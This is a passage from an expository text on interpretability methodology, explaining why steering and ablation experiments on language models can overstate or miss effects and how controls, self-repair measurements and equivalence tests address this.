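Measuring the effect at the chosen layer on held-out data removes the inflation. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, chooses each method's layer and strength on a validation set, and normally discards any direction that changes the output on unrelated text by a KL divergence of more than 0.1. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses training data to select the five neighbouring layers with the largest combined steering effect. When data are scarce, nested cross-validation repeats the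 selection inside each training portion and scores the result on the portion left out. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) checked its probes' layer selection this way and found an optimistic bias of at most 0.010, so the inflation can be small when there is enough data.

Another solution is to choose the layer by a measure other than the effect. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) ranks layers by how well they separate examples with and without a behaviour. In its most favourable setting, steering at the top-ranked layer achieved a median of 89 per cent of the best layer's improvement and required 5 steered runs instead of 110. A researcher can also report the results for every layer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) does this for one of its probe results. The AUROC stayed between 0.885 and 0.934 at every layer after the first, so the choice of layer made little difference.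 Where the choice did matter, the study treats its best-layer scores as optimistic upper bounds.

If there are no held-out data for choosing the layer, each control should also be measured at its own best layer. For example, if the tested direction's best effect over 32 layers is 3.0 points, and the random directions' best effects over the same layers average 2.1, the excess is 0.9 points. If the random directions' average effect at a single layer is zero, comparing 3.0 with that average would give an excess of 3.0 points, more than three times as large.

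Controls are still necessary with held-out data, because the selected layer may be one where the network is unusually sensitive to any change. The large effect measured there would recur on new inputs, but random directions at that layer would have large effects too.

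## What does it show when the intervention has no effect?

If a network doesn't use a property, removing it should leave the output unchanged. But removing a property that the network does use can leave the output unchanged too, for at least five reasons:

- The network holds a second copy of the property, in another component or at another token, and that copy is enough to produce the same output.
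- Later layers compensate, either by working out the property again or by changing what they add to the residual stream.
- The network encodes the property nonlinearly, and the intervention removes only what a linear probe can find.
- The intervention comes too late, after the layers that read the property have already run.
- The experiment has too little data, or too insensitive a measure, to distinguish the effect from zero.

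### Two copies of one property

Suppose a network stores the subject's number in two activations, A and B. Both are 1 when the subject is plural and 0 when it is singular. A later layer makes the logit for "are" 2 higher than the logit for "is" if A or B is 1, and 2 lower if both are 0. Removing an activation sets it to 0. The table shows what happens on a sentence with a plural subject.

| Removed | A | B | Logit of "are" minus logit of "is" | Effect |
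|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 |

A researcher who removed the activations one at a time would find two effects of exactly zero, even though the choice of verb depends entirely on the pair. Having two copies leads to this result only when one copy alone already produces the full response. If the later layer computed 2A + 2B − 2 instead, the intact network would give the same outputs, but removing either activation would have an effect of 2.

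Adding the property can show that the network uses it even when removing it has no effect. On a sentence with a singular subject, setting A to 1 is enough to change the verb to "are". If the later layer had required both activations to be 1, the results would be reversed, because removing either one would make the answer wrong and adding only one would have no effect. Running both tests therefore catches cases that either alone would miss.

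INLP keeps removing directions until a new probe can no longer decode the property. This also removes a second linear copy in the same vector, but not copies at other tokens or in other layers.

### Overdetermined causes

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) connects this problem to an old one in the philosophy of causation. On David Lewis's account, an event depends on a cause if the event would happen with the cause and would not happen without it. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. The bottle would still have broken without either one of the rocks, so on this account the breaking depends on neither, even though both rocks broke the bottle. An ablation tests for the same kind of dependence, so ablating A or B alone misses its causal role in the same way.

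Philosophers distinguish this from preemption, where Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first but Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed. In a network, Billy's rock corresponds to a backup component that takes over only when the primary one fails. Mueller says that simple ablation would find the primary component and miss the backup. That seems right only if the backup compensates incompletely, because with a perfect backup, ablating the primary component would have no effect and ablation would miss both.

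It is unclear how common true overdetermination is. When Mueller wrote, researchers had found preemption in large language models but had not demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination. The effects of components that push in the same direction usually add up, so each has some effect of its own. Mueller worries more about bias in which features are missed. If networks store some kinds of features more redundantly than others, ablating one component at a time will consistently miss the more redundant kinds. Mueller recommends intervening on sets of components, and injecting activations as well as removing them.

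### How much later layers compensate

To measure compensation, researchers compare two effects of a component. Its direct effect is what its output adds to an answer's logit, with everything later in the network held at its normal value. Its total effect is how much the logit changes when they remove the component and let the later layers recompute. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3.

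McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared total and direct effects in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model, on 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a layer's output might also disrupt later layers that rely on it. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller.

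In their main example, McGrath and colleagues removed the attention output of layer 18 in Chinchilla, and the attention output of layer 20 then contributed more to the answer. Some late MLPs normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, and after the removal they lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Compensation tracked the direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92 per cent of the variance. Compensation was incomplete on average at every layer after the thirteenth, so these removals did have an effect, but one small enough for a noisy experiment to miss. Earlier researchers had suggested that networks learn to compensate because of dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training, but this cannot explain the compensation in Chinchilla, which was trained without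 dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most models. In every model family they tried, the rest of the model compensated for the removal of many late heads, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the head's lost contribution, so removing a head that had been helping made the right answer more likely.

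Part of the compensation doesn't come from other components at all. Just before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual vector by a scale S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the vector, and the division then enlarges everything that is left. If L is the original logit of the right answer, D is the change in the head's direct effect and S′ is the scale after the removal, then

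change in logit = (S/S′ − 1)L + (S/S′)D.

With L = 15, D = −0.5 and a scale ratio of 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2 per cent change in the scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough guide, that rescaling offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. They recommend holding the scale fixed during an ablation, or at least not setting outputs to zero, because that tends to change the vector's length most.

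### Backups that start and opponents that stop

An intervention can have no effect because a later component compensates, either by replacing the removed contribution or by no longer cancelling it. Suppose a component adds 1 to a logit and a later component always subtracts whatever the first one added. Removing the first component changes nothing, and the null result is correct because that component had no net effect in the intact network either. If the later component instead adds 1 only when the first one's contribution is missing, the null result is misleading, because the first component was producing the increase in the intact network.

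Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like repair is mostly opposition that stops. They had four models, from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They moved those neurons in steps from their normal value (λ = 1) through a neutral value (λ = 0) to their value on the opposite statement (λ = −1). At each step they measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the verdict, and fitted the line

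contribution = own + γλ.

The slope γ differed reliably from zero for 68 directions. For 52 of these it was negative, so the direction contributed more as the signal weakened. If a backup switched on, the contributions should jump at some value of λ. Instead, the fitted lines predicted the contributions fairly well at intermediate values that Ahmad and colleagues had not used for fitting. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response. This need not conflict with Rushing and Nanda's 30 per cent, because moving a neuron to its opposite value doesn't necessarily shorten the residual vector. Ahmad and colleagues studied one task with a one-word answer, and all 81 of their directions had some connection to words for truth or falsity.

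GPT-2 small seems to have real backup heads. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that removing the three heads that normally supply "Mary" in the John-and-Mary task lowers the logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Gong and colleagues also prove that activations, gradients and single-head ablations on the intact network can all fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant head. Their method therefore measures each head's effect before and after removing the primary heads, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. This identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact network.

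The same head can fit the description of a backup or an opponent. Suppose the primary signal contributes λ to the answer, and a later head contributes own + γλ, following Ahmad and colleagues' line, with own = 1 and γ = −1. The head looks dormant at λ = 1, where it contributes 0, and looks like a backup at λ = 0, where it contributes 1. The total is 1 in both cases. The label matters less than the effect of removing both the primary signal and the head. Here, removing both lowers the total to 0, so the network depends on the pair. If own were 0, the total would be 0 at every λ, and removing both would change nothing.

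Compensation can also occur during ordinary operation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2 but not GPT-2 or Phi. The average cosine between what two adjacent layers add is about −0.2, and changing the strength of one layer's contribution also changed the next layer's correction. The measured effect of removing something from one layer is therefore what remains after a correction that the next layer would have made anyway. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both kinds of response in Pythia-410M. Removing ten retrieval heads one by one made the backup heads contribute more, while the heads that suppress copying did less and less until their suppression was almost gone. That source of compensation had then run out, which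 is one reason why removing several components can reveal an effect that removing one does not.

### When the removed property comes back

Erasing a property from the activations can fail in a similar way. Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time, let the remaining layers run, and trained new probes on those layers. When the target word was visible, much of the information came back after removals from the first seven layers, and the new probes scored only 6 to 13 percentage points lower than on the intact network. After removals from later layers, they scored 17 to 46 points lower.

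When the target word was hidden, however, later layers recovered little of the part-of-speech information that had been removed. After a removal from the second layer, probes on later layers scored between 32.7 and 42.1 per cent, compared with 31.8 per cent for always guessing the most common class. A visible word's vector probably still identifies the word after the removal, so later layers can recompute that "cats", for example, is a noun. For a hidden word, BERT has to infer the part of speech from the context, which the removal had also damaged.

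If removing a property has no effect, but the property is decodable again two layers later, the experiment hasn't tested what the network does without it. Researchers should therefore train new probes on the layers after the intervention as well as on the altered vectors. Recovery of the property doesn't show that BERT needs it, since later layers could rebuild it without using it.

An intervention may also have no effect because it comes after the network has already used the property. Elazar and colleagues suggested this explanation for why removing phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer did no harm, and their tests on earlier layers give it some support. When the target word was hidden, removing phrase starts did the most damage at layers 5 and 7, and removing phrase ends did the most at layer 6. But removing phrase starts did little damage even at those layers, and the original null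 result came from the experiment in which the word was visible.

### A positive control that failed

A positive control applies the same method, at the same place and with the same measure, to a property that the network certainly uses. If that has no effect either, the null result for the property under test is very little evidence that the network doesn't use it. SteerCheck used such controls for steering, but they matter even more when removing a property seems to have no effect.

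Rozanova and colleagues had an unusually good check on the removal when they removed the right answer itself. One RoBERTa model's own accuracy barely changed, so the answer must still have been in the vector in a form that the model's output layer could read. Yet a new probe's accuracy at predicting the answer fell from 78 to 41 per cent, which on its own suggests that most of the information was gone. Rozanova and colleagues describe the output layer as linear, and if so, the probe missed a linear signal. The network's own output layer can therefore be a better check on the removal than a new probe.

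In a second RoBERTa model, removing the right answer lowered accuracy by 16.5 points, so the method could detect an effect there. Removing the two features that jointly determine the answer lowered it by only 1.7 points, but the model may still use these features. A vector that encodes the answer still carries information about the combination of features that produced it, so the removal must have been incomplete. The model had probably also combined the features into an answer in earlier layers, in which case its output layer would no longer depend on them. Rozanova and colleagues themselves reject the inference that a model doesn't use a feature if removing it doesn't lower accuracy.

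A positive control should also resemble the tested property in the number of directions it occupies and the size of its expected effect. In Elazar and colleagues' experiment on the last layer, removing coarse part of speech had a large effect, so their method could detect the use of some properties. But it removed about seven times as many directions for part of speech as for phrase starts, so this result is only weak evidence that the method would have detected the use of phrase starts. A closer match would be a copy of the network trained further to rely on phrase boundaries.

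### Removing the property everywhere

Removing a property from every layer and every token deals with duplicates, recomputation and timing together. If a researcher erases the subject's grammatical number only at the last token, attention can copy it back from the subject. Mueller raises a similar concern about erasing a concept from a single layer when some of the relevant information can bypass that layer.

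The erasers have to be fitted in order, from the first layer to the last, because each removal changes the activations that later layers receive. Erasing at every layer also causes more general damage, so a positive effect is harder to interpret and needs a random control applied to the same layers. A null result is stronger evidence against use, because performance stayed the same despite damage that made a fall more likely. A positive control is still needed, because nonlinear traces of the property can survive in every layer.

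### An equivalence test

A non-significant result means only that the data don't rule out an effect of zero. A small or noisy experiment can give that result even when the effect is large. To test whether the effect is too small to matter, researchers can use an equivalence test. They choose the smallest effect that would matter in advance, then run two one-sided tests, one against that effect and one against its negative. At the 5 per cent level, both tests pass if the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between those two values.

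Suppose the smallest effect of interest is 0.5 logits, and the excess effect of removing a property has a standard deviation of 2.0 across sentences. The table shows three possible results.

| Sentences | Estimated effect | Standard error | 90% interval | Differs from zero? | Smaller than 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.58 to 0.78 | Not shown | Not shown |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.06 to 0.26 | Not shown | Yes |
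| 400 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.14 to 0.46 | Yes | Yes |

The experiments in the top two rows have the same estimate, which isn't significantly different from zero in either, but only the larger experiment supports a claim that the effect is negligible. With 25 sentences, the estimate is one standard error below the limit of 0.5, which gives a p-value of 0.16. The interval for the smaller Qwen model in the capitulation study had the same weakness, because it included the reduction found in the larger model. In the bottom row, the effect is real but smaller than the researcher decided would matter.

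The researcher can calculate beforehand how many sentences are needed. If the true effect is zero, about 140 sentences give an 80 per cent chance of passing in this example. The standard error should also include the variation between random control directions, because the excess effect depends on their average effect. Adding sentences doesn't reduce that part of the error.

An equivalence test only helps with the problem of too little data. In the network that needs A or B, testing A on a million sentences would give an extremely narrow interval around zero, but it would still be wrong to conclude that the network doesn't use the subject's number.

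### "Not used" or "not shown to be used"?

Elazar and colleagues' decision rule allows only the weaker reading, but they use the stronger one when they discuss phrase boundaries, writing that BERT does not use these boundaries when predicting words.

There is a reasonable argument for allowing the stronger claim in some cases. Someone who thinks the network uses the property can always suggest another hidden copy or an undiscovered backup, and if no null result ever counts against use, these experiments can't test for it. But such explanations are plausible. Rozanova and colleagues' experiment gave a null result even for the right answer itself, and later layers in Chinchilla restored most of what a removal took away.

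A null result is stronger evidence that a network doesn't use a property if the test detects most properties that are used. Positive controls can provide a rough estimate of this detection rate. Suppose the test gives a null result for 95 per cent of unused properties. If it detects 90 per cent of used ones, a null result is 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, times as likely for an unused property as for a used one. Starting from even odds, the probability of use then falls to about 10 per cent. If the test detects only 30 per cent of used properties, the ratio is 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4, and the probability of use falls only to about 42 per cent. Removing a few directions from one layer probably has a detection rate closer to 30 per cent, at least in large models, so "not shown to be used" is the right default conclusion there.

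It is defensible to say that a network doesn't use a property if the property was removed at all layers and the experiment passed a positive control and an equivalence test, but the claim still needs to specify which kind of use it rules out. For example, the evidence on phrase boundaries fits the claim that BERT's word-prediction layer gets little or no benefit from a linear encoding of them, but it doesn't support the claim that BERT predicts words without using phrase boundaries anywhere.
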